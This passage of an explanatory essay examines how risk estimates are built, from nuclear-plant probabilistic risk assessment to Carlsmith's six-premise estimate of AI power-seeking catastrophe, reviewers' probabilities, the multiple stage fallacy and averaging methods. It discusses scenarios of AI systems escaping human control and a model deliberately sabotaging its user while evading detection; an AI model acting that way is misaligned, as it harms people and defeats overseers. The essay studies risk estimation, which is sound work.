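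This mixture is called risk-informed regulation, and regulators can use it to loosen rules as well as to tighten them. It has also brought back absolute numbers. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), a survey covering more than twenty organisations, found that many regulators now set a target for core-damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. The US objective is one in 10,000, while the Netherlands has a limit of one in a million. The UK uses numerical targets to aid decisions, and the regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set none.

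Some countries also set thresholds for changes to a plant. The Czech Republic allows a change if it adds less than 5 in a million to the yearly core-damage frequency and meets other conditions. Under such a rule, an estimate ten times too low can lead the regulator to approve a change it should have rejected.

### What changed at the plants

The Zion plant in Illinois is the clearest case of a model leading to a repair. NUREG-1150 attributed 85% of the plant's estimated core-damage frequency to one problem. If the plant lost a particular supply of cooling water, the seals on its main coolant pumps could fail and let water out of the reactor. The owner, Commonwealth Edison, agreed to make the water supply more reliable, install better seals and improve its operating procedures. Removing the problem completely would cut the estimate to about a seventh of its original value, close to the figures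 for similar plants.

The committee's report in Taylor lists other improvements that came from PRAs. Plant owners added backup equipment to the systems that feed water to the steam generators and protected safety equipment from floods. Sweden and Germany changed reactor designs in response to their own studies. In 1975, Rasmussen's team had identified station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, as an important risk, but the NRC didn't issue a rule on it until 1988.

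Estimates for the two plants that Rasmussen's team had studied had also fallen by 1990. For Surry, in Virginia, the median core-damage frequency fell from about one in 17,000 a year to one in 43,000. The plant now had connections that let its two reactors share emergency cooling equipment. These lowered the estimate by more than pump-seal failures raised it. The original team had left out those failures, which made a small loss of coolant ten times as likely.

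At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the estimate fell by a factor of 15. Part of the drop came from modifications, such as a way to vent the containment (the strong building around the reactor). Another part came from new calculations of how much power the reactor would produce if it failed to shut down, which lowered the estimate without making the plant safer. A fall in modelled risk therefore doesn't reliably measure how much safety has improved.

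The estimates didn't become much more certain either. The 95th percentile of Surry's core-damage frequency was 5.8 times the median in the original study and 5.6 times in NUREG-1150. For Peach Bottom, the ratio rose from 4.5 to 6.8.

### Measured signs of safety

*I Still Have Nightmares About That Class* (Siu, 2021), a talk by an NRC risk specialist, summarizes US event reports from 1969 to 2019, covering about 4,360 reactor-years. Analysts search these reports for "precursors", events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. Siu found no significant precursor since 2002, apart from one case still under review. Reported violations of safety requirements also fell, from 2,895 in 1987 to 1,473 in 1997.

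Both trends are encouraging, but neither shows how much PRA contributed. The NRC required many other changes after Three Mile Island, and there was no comparison group of similar plants without PRA. The precursor record also depends partly on risk models, because analysts use them to judge how close each event came to core damage. The repairs at Zion are better evidence that the method helped, because they resulted directly from the analysis.

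### Predicted and observed accidents

By 2021 the world's power reactors had run for about 18,700 reactor-years. Siu lists three core-damage accidents in that time: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the accidents damaged five reactors in all. A wider count that includes less famous accidents reached eight in a little over 15,000 reactor-years.

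| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 18,700 | 1 in 6,200 |
| Damaged reactors worldwide | 5 | 18,700 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Wider count of accidents | 8 | 15,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Accidents in the US, 1969–2019 | 1 | 4,360 | 1 in 4,400 |

Rasmussen's figure of one in 17,000 fits the record surprisingly well. It implies about 1.1 accidents in 18,700 reactor-years, with about a 10% chance of three or more. The first two observed rates and the American one fall within the factor of 5 that the study gave as its uncertainty, although one in 3,700 only just does. A rate of one in 100,000 fits much worse, because it implies only about a 0.1% chance of three or more accidents.

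Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, later said that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". Bartel quotes him as adding that the study had missed no important accident sequence. His defence is fair about the size of the number but gives the study too much credit for getting it right. Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of accidents that begin inside a plant running at full power. The worst damage at Fukushima followed a tsunami, which their total didn't cover. A forecast can come close to the observed rate partly because accidents it left out made up for predicted ones that didn't happen.

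The first reason analysts disagree about the comparison is that they disagree about what to count. The three Fukushima meltdowns had a common cause, so counting them as independent events exaggerates how much evidence they provide, but counting them as one event hides the fact that a single flood can destroy several reactors.

They also disagree about which reactors to group together. Chernobyl had a Soviet design, and its staff were breaking procedures to complete a test, so an engineer assessing a modern American plant may reasonably leave it out. Siu adds that old accidents become less relevant as plants change, and that a worldwide average is weak evidence about any one plant.

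John Downer, a sociologist who studies how experts establish that technologies are reliable, is suspicious of this kind of reasoning. He argues that after each accident, experts protect the credibility of their calculations by saying that the plant was different, somebody broke the rules, or engineers have since fixed the fault. Some of these explanations are true, but if experts have one for every accident, no accident can show that the models are wrong.

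Even without these disputes, there have been too few accidents to estimate the rate precisely. With one accident in 4,360 reactor-years, the 95% confidence interval for the American rate runs from about one in 800 reactor-years to one in 170,000. For the three accidents worldwide, it runs from about one in 2,100 to one in 30,000. The worldwide interval rules out one in 100,000 as the average over the whole history of nuclear power, but not as the rate for a plant that has been improved since 1990.

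The difference matters for policy. The world has about 440 power reactors. If their average core-damage frequency is one in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one core-damage accident in the next 20 years is nearly 60%. If it is one in 100,000, the chance is about 8%.

Manufacturers' estimates for new designs are lower still. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a summary by an anti-nuclear campaign group, cites an estimate by the French company Areva of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years. Even if all 440 reactors were of that design, this would imply only about one accident every 3,600 years. The 1979 warning about estimates far below experience fully applies here. The group also cites Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who found that statistical studies of accidents "almost universally" conclude that PRA badly underestimates the risk.

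*Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2024), a more recent criticism from within engineering, starts from PRA's poor record on accidents that have happened. It concludes that decisions should take account of the actual harm accidents do, including financial losses and social disruption.

The NRC has given a reason for still using models now that there are accidents to count. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) treat PRA as a tool for supporting decisions, and a plant owner can't work out which pump to replace from a count of past accidents. That is a reason to use PRA to guide repairs, but it leaves open whether PRA's totals are right. Siu later warned that using PRA to "prove" a facility safe could damage the tool.

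### The case against the rankings

The Union of Concerned Scientists, whose founder Henry Kendall had attacked the original study, doubted that even the rankings were reliable. Its report *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000) compared two plants that Westinghouse had designed to be identical, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas. At Callaway, the most likely route to core damage was a broken pipe that flooded a room full of electrical equipment. At Wolf Creek, a flood in the same room was supposedly ten times less likely to damage the core. A small loss of coolant ranked fifth among the routes to core damage at Callaway but eighteenth at Wolf Creek, where its estimated chance of damaging the core was 20 times lower.

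The owners had used different methods and assumptions. This is strong evidence against comparing plants whose analysts worked separately. It also casts doubt on rankings within a plant, because at least one of the twin plants probably had its priorities wrong. It is weaker evidence against using one model to compare two designs, because the method stays the same.

The lack of rules made these differences worse. Owners could even choose their own definition of core damage, with some using the water level in the reactor and others the temperature of the fuel's metal casing. In 2004, the NRC responded to this part of the criticism by issuing guidance on how to judge whether a PRA is good enough for its purpose.

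Lochbaum also found assumptions that had little to do with how plants operate. In one analysis of a used-fuel pool, workers began to restore cooling as soon as the water reached 125°F. Two engineers pointed out that the plant had no instruments to measure the temperature, but the NRC kept the assumption. According to Lochbaum, the assumption lowered the calculated probability by a factor of at least 10, and perhaps 100.

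Human error posed a wider problem. In February 2000 a government laboratory in Idaho reported on 20 recent events at nuclear plants. Human performance accounted for more than 90% of the importance of those events on average, but only 5–8% of the risk in PRAs. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because the first covers events that happened and the second covers all the accidents in a model. Still, a gap that large suggests that the models gave human error too little weight, so it could rank below less dangerous equipment failures.

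Lochbaum concluded that the assumptions he criticized all made accidents look less likely than they were. He was probably right about those assumptions, but he chose which ones to criticize. Other errors overstated the risk, as in the estimates of released radioactivity.

### Where the inputs improved

Those estimates are the best example of how decades of evidence can improve a model. Rasmussen's team assumed that every core melt would end in containment failure and that iodine would escape as a vapour. After Three Mile Island released so little, the NRC and the industry paid for experiments. Researchers recognized that iodine combines with caesium to form a water-soluble compound, and that Surry's concrete containment could withstand about 130 pounds per square inch instead of 80. In NUREG-1150, Surry's containment stayed intact in about 80% of core-damage accidents.

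Engineers also collected better data on how often equipment fails, but mainly for equipment that fails fairly often. The NRC's 1984 review found that the data were fairly good for frequent events but poor for rare ones. The smallest probabilities depend on highly reliable systems, which have few failures to learn from.

The nuclear record therefore supports the limited claim that a model with many weak inputs helped engineers find faults from the start, and that its numbers became more useful where people kept testing them against experiments and operating experience. The record doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the probabilities and how much from drawing the trees, because engineers always did both. It also doesn't show what happens when an organization relies for decades on guesses that nobody replaces, since no nuclear regulator ran its PRAs that way.

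Some individual inputs went uncorrected. Between 1985 and 1994, US plants reported 3,540 design errors, almost one a day. When the NRC's chairman asked in 1999 how the risk assessments dealt with such errors, the agency's head of research, Ashok Thadani, replied that they didn't, and called this "a recognized weakness". In practice, the models gave design errors a probability of zero. Thadani said that a design either had a fault or it didn't, so probabilities weren't the way to handle it.

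## Does splitting a risk into stages give a better estimate?

Rasmussen's team could estimate the probability of a core melt from the failures of pumps, valves and operators because engineers had some record of each. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried the same approach on a risk with no such record. He wanted to estimate the probability that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems it can't control. He split this scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

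| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
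| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith argued for most of these numbers at length, so they are better than placeholders. But they are one person's judgements, and he called the total "highly-unstable". Low-end and high-end inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and sampling from distributions narrowed that range only a little. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

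### Why Carlsmith doubled the total

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate of the chance of catastrophe was now above 10%. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains why. He had previously put it at 5%, with a 65% chance that machines would exist that outperform humans in science, strategy and persuasion. Those figures imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such machines exist, so on seeing them he should be 92% sure that things would be fine. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that.

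None of the probabilities for the last five premises looks unreasonable alone. Carlsmith noticed the problem only when he multiplied them (0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.08) and asked whether he believed the result. Anyone with a chain of guessed probabilities can easily do the same check, but it doesn't show that the new number is right. Carlsmith compares his case to that of a nervous passenger, who shouldn't conclude that planes are dangerous just because he expects to panic on one. Carlsmith trusted his own future fear because he would know more by then, but admitted that this was a judgement call.

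### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The twelve whose reviews are published gave overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% (one in 5 million) to more than 77%. The median is about 3%, but it means little when the highest estimate is nearly 4 million times the lowest.

The probabilities for the separate premises are more informative than the totals. Leopold Aschenbrenner's total was a tenth of Carlsmith's, although the two gave identical probabilities for three of the six premises. David Wallace, a philosopher, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both arrived at 2%. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, while the engineer was nearly sure that somebody would but expected people to correct the problems before they did great damage.

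| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Wallace | Engineer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 65% | 95% | 10% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 20% | 75% | 90% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | no answer | 70% | 40% |
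| Stated total | 5% | 0.5% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The last column gives the median final estimates from a larger review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for the review. The superforecasters made their estimates alone, then questioned each other's views as a team, and last updated their answers in May 2023. They thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely.

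Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument. Part of the gap may come from using medians, because the product of several medians needn't equal the median of everyone's products. But that can't explain why Daniel Kokotajlo's own six probabilities multiply to 44% when he put the overall risk at 65%. He may have been counting routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or he may have distrusted the multiplication, a worry he raised in his review.

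The superforecasters also answered a shorter version of the question. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that it escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, more than twice their answer to the six-premise version, though the later deadline must account for some of the difference.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how well a good record on short-term questions predicts accuracy on questions about 2070. He also thought the sixth premise was mostly about ethics, which is fair, since a good forecasting record doesn't make someone right about what makes a future valuable. If the superforecasters had agreed with him on that premise and kept their other estimates, the product of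 their medians would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied the probabilities (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast to illustrate what he considered a general error. When he wrote the essay, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

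Yudkowsky's main objection is that people don't properly condition each stage on the earlier ones. They may know to imagine a world in which Trump has already won four times, but they change their minds less than they would if they saw it happen.

A small model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that he is weak and passes with probability 0.4. Before the race, his chance at any single stage is 50%, just as Silver assumed. But his chance of passing all six is

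0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11

This is seven times Silver's figure. If a candidate passes the first four stages, he is probably one of the strong candidates, and his chance of passing the remaining two is 72%, very close to the markets' estimate for Trump.

People also avoid probabilities close to one, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. Someone who thinks each of six stages will probably happen could honestly give every stage 80% or 95%, but the overall estimate would be 26% in the first case and 74% in the second. The problem grows with the number of stages, since somebody who answers 80% every time will put an event at 51% after three stages and 11% after ten. To keep the estimate at 50% over ten stages, they would have to answer 93% each time. A motivated sceptic can therefore make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

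Finally, a chain of stages leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith called the product of his probabilities a lower bound because somebody might, for example, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. He thought such cases would add a percentage point or two.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that splitting an outcome into alternative routes can inflate its probability. If somebody lists ten independent ways for a project to fail and gives each a 5% chance, the project's chance of failure comes to about 40%. The choice between listing stages and listing routes can therefore change the estimate a lot, particularly when nobody has measured any of the numbers.

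### Soares's version and the replies

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith, used this to criticize the report directly in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards a total probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean, and Soares suspected that the multi-stage format had produced it.

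The coincidence is weak evidence, because many sensible estimates would also fall between 1.5% and 12.5%. Carlsmith had tried a three-premise version in an appendix and got about 5% again (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20), but he had deliberately made the two versions consistent, so the match doesn't show that the number of stages made no difference. Soares's own answers are better evidence that adding stages lowers an estimate. He quickly gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-premise version, which makes 77%. He then guessed that his answers for the six-premise version would multiply to less, tried it, and got 69%. His estimate fell by eight percentage points even though he was watching for this mistake.

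Soares's remedy, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), was to write the case for survival as a chain too. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, moderate-looking probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. He maintained that survival, rather than ruin, depends on a chain of conditions, because most possible outcomes are ruinous.

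Carlsmith replied that the survival chain only works if humanity needs all three things, and he saw no reason to be sure of that. A competent research community might, for instance, solve the problem in less than 20 years. This is a good reply, and it shows that arithmetic alone can't settle the dispute. One has to know a good deal about AI to say whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires several things to all happen.

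A single overall guess doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A person who gives that prediction one number can easily forget some of its parts. If a hidden factor connects the stages, such as Trump being a good campaigner, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise with its own probability.

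Explicit stages also give critics something specific to correct. Soares argued that an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably go on to kill everyone, so premise 5 should be very likely once premise 4 is true. Carlsmith answered that he had been thinking about revising premise 5 for this reason. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double the total from 5% to 10%. If Carlsmith had published only the total, Soares could have called it too low but could not have said where the mistake was.

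Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) describes a similar experience with his model of cronics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky had called the model an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. His first version did contain so many "other" categories that unnamed problems alone gave a 75% chance of failure, which he fixed after a reader noticed.

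Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprises in a row, but thought the method better than a single guess. He pointed to conversion funnels, in which an online business estimates what share of people get through each step towards a purchase and multiplies the rates. These estimates do fairly well. However, a business can count the people who reach each step, so the success of funnels supports multiplying measured rates but is little evidence for multiplying guesses. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal sensibly argues that events that need several steps really are less likely, but that every additional guess is another chance for a large error.

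### What people miss in a fault tree

The evidence so far has been a few forecasts and many arguments. Psychologists have tested how people respond to risks that are split into parts, starting with the diagrams engineers use.

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". The students imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and divided them among the branches. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of these branches. That group should have moved the missing cases to "all other problems", raising it from about 8 cases to about 47, but they put only 14 there.

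Experienced mechanics did better, but they too increased "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. It is natural to trust an official-looking diagram in this way, but doing so is especially risky when the model was built quickly. For example, the Delegation Risk Framework's $56 total for its chatbot would not have prompted a reader to look for the data leak it left out.

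The car experiment had another result that matters for sums of harm modes. When Fischhoff and his colleagues split one branch into two, people judged that kind of problem to be more important, although the possible faults were the same.

### The unpacking effect

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around this in 1994, which they called support theory. Its central idea is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain "support", s, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

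s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Replacing A with a list of its parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so s(A) usually goes up and the judged probability rises with it. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect.

In one of their studies, 120 Stanford students estimated the percentage of American deaths due to different causes. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so splitting the category made the estimate more accurate. Splitting made the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate, because the single estimate was 32%, the parts added up to 53%, and the true figure was about 8%. Splitting raised both estimates, even though only the one for natural causes had been too low.

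Physicians also judge a set of possibilities more likely when more of them are named. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 physicians. Some saw a list of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Others saw the same list with three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. In another of their experiments, 52 physicians each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a hospital patient. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

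The effect can distort the sum of harm modes that delegation models use. A team that replaces "deploys buggy code" with separate lines for crashes, lost data and wrong prices will probably get a higher total, even though the code is the same. Because adding stages to a chain tends to lower a guessed risk and adding lines to a sum tends to raise it, a modeller who does both can reach almost any total using only numbers that look reasonable.

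### When splitting makes estimates more accurate

Other experiments used questions with known answers. In 1975, J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues asked people how many rolls of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. Some guessed directly, while others estimated quantities such as the number of cameras and the rolls used per camera, which the experimenters then multiplied. Splitting the question generally gave more accurate answers, and it helped most with questions people knew least about.

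In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Armstrong looked more closely at when splitting works. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting had improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but gave no advantage on six others. They then ran new experiments with 280 people, ten problems and 1,078 estimates. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made estimates of the other quantities worse.

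A direct guess at a huge, unfamiliar number can easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or more. Splitting the number into two components can reduce that error. If people are typically wrong by a factor of 2 about each component, and the errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. But if the direct guess would have been wrong by a factor of only 1.5, splitting makes the estimate worse.

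Not every study has found a benefit. When Max Henrion and colleagues (1993) asked people for probability distributions instead of single numbers, splitting the quantities into parts made people neither more accurate nor better at judging their own uncertainty.

Splitting improves an estimate when people know the parts better than the whole. The people in the Polaroid study had seen cameras and had some idea of how much film a family uses, but nobody has comparable experience of what happens after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. A long chain of conditional probabilities about unprecedented events often doesn't meet this condition, so these results may not apply to small AI risks, even though a one-in-a-million chance is extreme and uncertain.

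Splitting a risk into stages can improve an estimate of how many customers a chatbot's wrong answers harm each year. A company can multiply the number of queries by the share that get a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers that customers act on, and the share of those that cause harm. It has logs for the first quantity and can test for the second, so it only has to guess the last two. The probability that a model will deliberately sabotage its user is much harder to estimate better this way. An analyst can split it into the chances that the model has a motive, finds an opportunity and escapes detection, but may have to guess all three. The split still helps people see where they disagree, as it did for Carlsmith and Soares, but it gives them little reason to trust the product more than a direct guess.

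## What happens when uncertain numbers are multiplied?

Multiplying a chain of guessed probabilities gives a single number that doesn't show how far off it may be. The possible error depends on how uncertain each guess is and whether the errors tend to cancel.

### Six uncertain factors

Suppose a harm requires six things to go wrong, and an analyst's best guess is that each has a probability of 0.1 if the ones before it have happened. The product is one in a million. The analyst is 90% confident that each true probability is within a factor of 3 of the guess, between about 0.033 and 0.3. The easiest way to express this uncertainty is with a lognormal distribution, which the first nuclear study used, because the logarithm of each probability then follows a bell curve.

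Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the product is the sum of six logarithms. If the errors are independent, the variances of those logarithms add up too (a variance is a standard deviation, σ, squared). The rest is arithmetic:

1. On a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. A factor of 3 is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 on the logarithmic scale, so σ ≈ 1.10 / 1.645 ≈ 0.67.
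2. Each factor has a variance of σ² ≈ 0.446, and six of them add up to 6σ² ≈ 2.68.
3. The standard deviation of the sum is √2.68 ≈ 1.64.
4. The 90% range therefore extends 1.645 × 1.64 ≈ 2.69 either way, and e^2.69 ≈ 15.

So the analyst knows the product to within a factor of about 15, which means between one in 15 million and one in 68,000.

The one in a million is the median of this distribution, with half the probability on each side. The mean is higher:

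mean = median × e^(nσ²/2) = median × e^1.34 ≈ 3.8 × median

That makes the mean risk about one in 260,000. The mean is higher because an upward error by a factor of 15 adds 14 millionths to the risk, while a downward error by the same factor removes less than one millionth.

The analyst can calculate this mean without a simulation. Each factor has a mean of 0.125, or 1.25 times its median, and 0.125⁶ gives the same one in 260,000. But the analyst has to know whether the original 0.1 was a median or a mean, and people who enter a number into a model rarely say which.

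All this assumes that the six errors are unrelated. An analyst who underestimates what AI systems can do may set all six guesses too low. If the errors all run together, the range grows to a factor of 3⁶ = 729 either way, from one in 729 million to one in 1,400. (These are errors in the estimates. Whether the failures themselves tend to happen together is a separate question.)

In that case the formula gives a mean about 3,000 times the median. This is nonsense, because more than half of that mean comes from cases in which all six "probabilities" are greater than one.

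### Probabilities near one

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed one. This hardly matters for a factor with a median of 0.1 and a range of a factor of 3, since only about 0.03% of the distribution lies above one. With the same range and a median of 0.8, which Carlsmith gave for the second of his premises about AI catastrophe, 37% of the distribution lies above one.

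One remedy is to apply the bell curve to the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), because that logarithm can take any value while p stays between zero and one. The uncertainty in p then becomes lopsided, since a probability of 0.8 can rise by at most a quarter but can fall to a tenth or a hundredth of its value. The product of several fairly high probabilities can therefore be too high by a much larger factor than it can be too low.

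### The missing aliens

The best-known case in which distributions changed a conclusion concerns extraterrestrial life. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, and how long a civilization stays detectable. Many published estimates are large, so the absence of any sign of aliens seems puzzling. Physicists call this the Fermi paradox.

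Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using point estimates. They start with an invented example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization arising at a star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a product of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

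Drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time. The mean is still 100 civilizations, but the median is about 9, because a few galaxies with very many civilizations raise the mean. The point estimate gives the same mean but understates the chance of an empty galaxy by more than 42 powers of ten.

For the real equation, they gave most factors wide ranges, such as 100 years to 10 billion years for how long a civilization stays detectable. The origin of life was by far the most uncertain. They gave its rate a lognormal distribution with a median of one origin per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). To keep the fraction of planets with life below one, they converted the rate into the chance of at least one origin:

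fraction with life = 1 − e^(−rate)

A rate of one gives 63%, and a rate of 100 gives practically 100%.

The mean number of civilizations was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The mean was this high even though the calculation gave a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

The standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement, and it affects the conclusion about the universe far more than the one about the galaxy. If it were 5 and everything else stayed the same, the chance of being alone in the galaxy would only fall to about 30%, but the chance of being alone in the universe would fall from 38% to about 1%. The conclusion about the galaxy also held up when Sandberg and colleagues relied less on their own judgement. They drew each factor at random from other scientists' published estimates and got a 30% chance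 that we are alone in the galaxy.

### From aliens to AI

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applied this second method to Carlsmith's chain of premises. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 contest, though Open Philanthropy noted that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Assuming somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), they estimated the probability of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe in which the AGI escapes human control. The average estimates for the steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, the same people gave an average of 23.2%.

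Then Bates drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates summarized the set as 1.6% and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

The low products come from the lopsidedness described above, because one very low answer can reduce the product by more than a high answer to another step can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If a respondent instead answers 10% for the fifth step, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising the sixth answer to 100% only brings it back to 1.3%.

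### Which average?

Bates got the 1.6% by converting each product into odds, taking the geometric mean and converting the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 products is 9.7%, six times as high.

If the products describe worlds we might be living in, the arithmetic mean is the right average. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. Across many such cases, about 25% would end in disaster, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 3%. If 5% of the possible worlds in Bates's results have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%.

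The geometric mean also gives different answers depending on whether one averages before or after multiplying. Bates got the 18.7% by averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying the averages, and got 1.6% by multiplying first and then averaging the products. The arithmetic mean gives 9.7% in either order when the draws are independent.

The geometric mean has good uses in a different problem, combining several people's opinions about one event. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, the geometric mean gives the same result as updating on everyone's opinions by the rules of probability. One person who is badly wrong also distorts it less than they distort the arithmetic mean. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in 10, the arithmetic mean is 1%, which is far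 too high, while the geometric mean of the odds is about one in 20 million.

That example comes from a reader's reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the arithmetic mean. Other readers replied that averaging log odds had done better on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The essay's best argument is that the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 100%. For example, three experts might consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, with each expert giving 50% to a different outcome and 25% to the other two. Averaging their log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds, gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome a third.

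Forecasters can reasonably use geometric means to combine opinions, but each of Bates's products mixes answers from several people, so it isn't any one person's opinion.

This mixing also treats respondents' disagreement as six separate disagreements, when it may be a single one about how dangerous AI is. Suppose one respondent gives each of the six steps 20% and another gives each 95%. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 0.006% and 74%, which average 37%. If a computer instead picks one of the two answers at random for each step, the average product is 3.6%. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlations between a respondent's answers, but judged them too weak in the survey to change the conclusion. Still, when Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean was 17.3%, not 9.7%.

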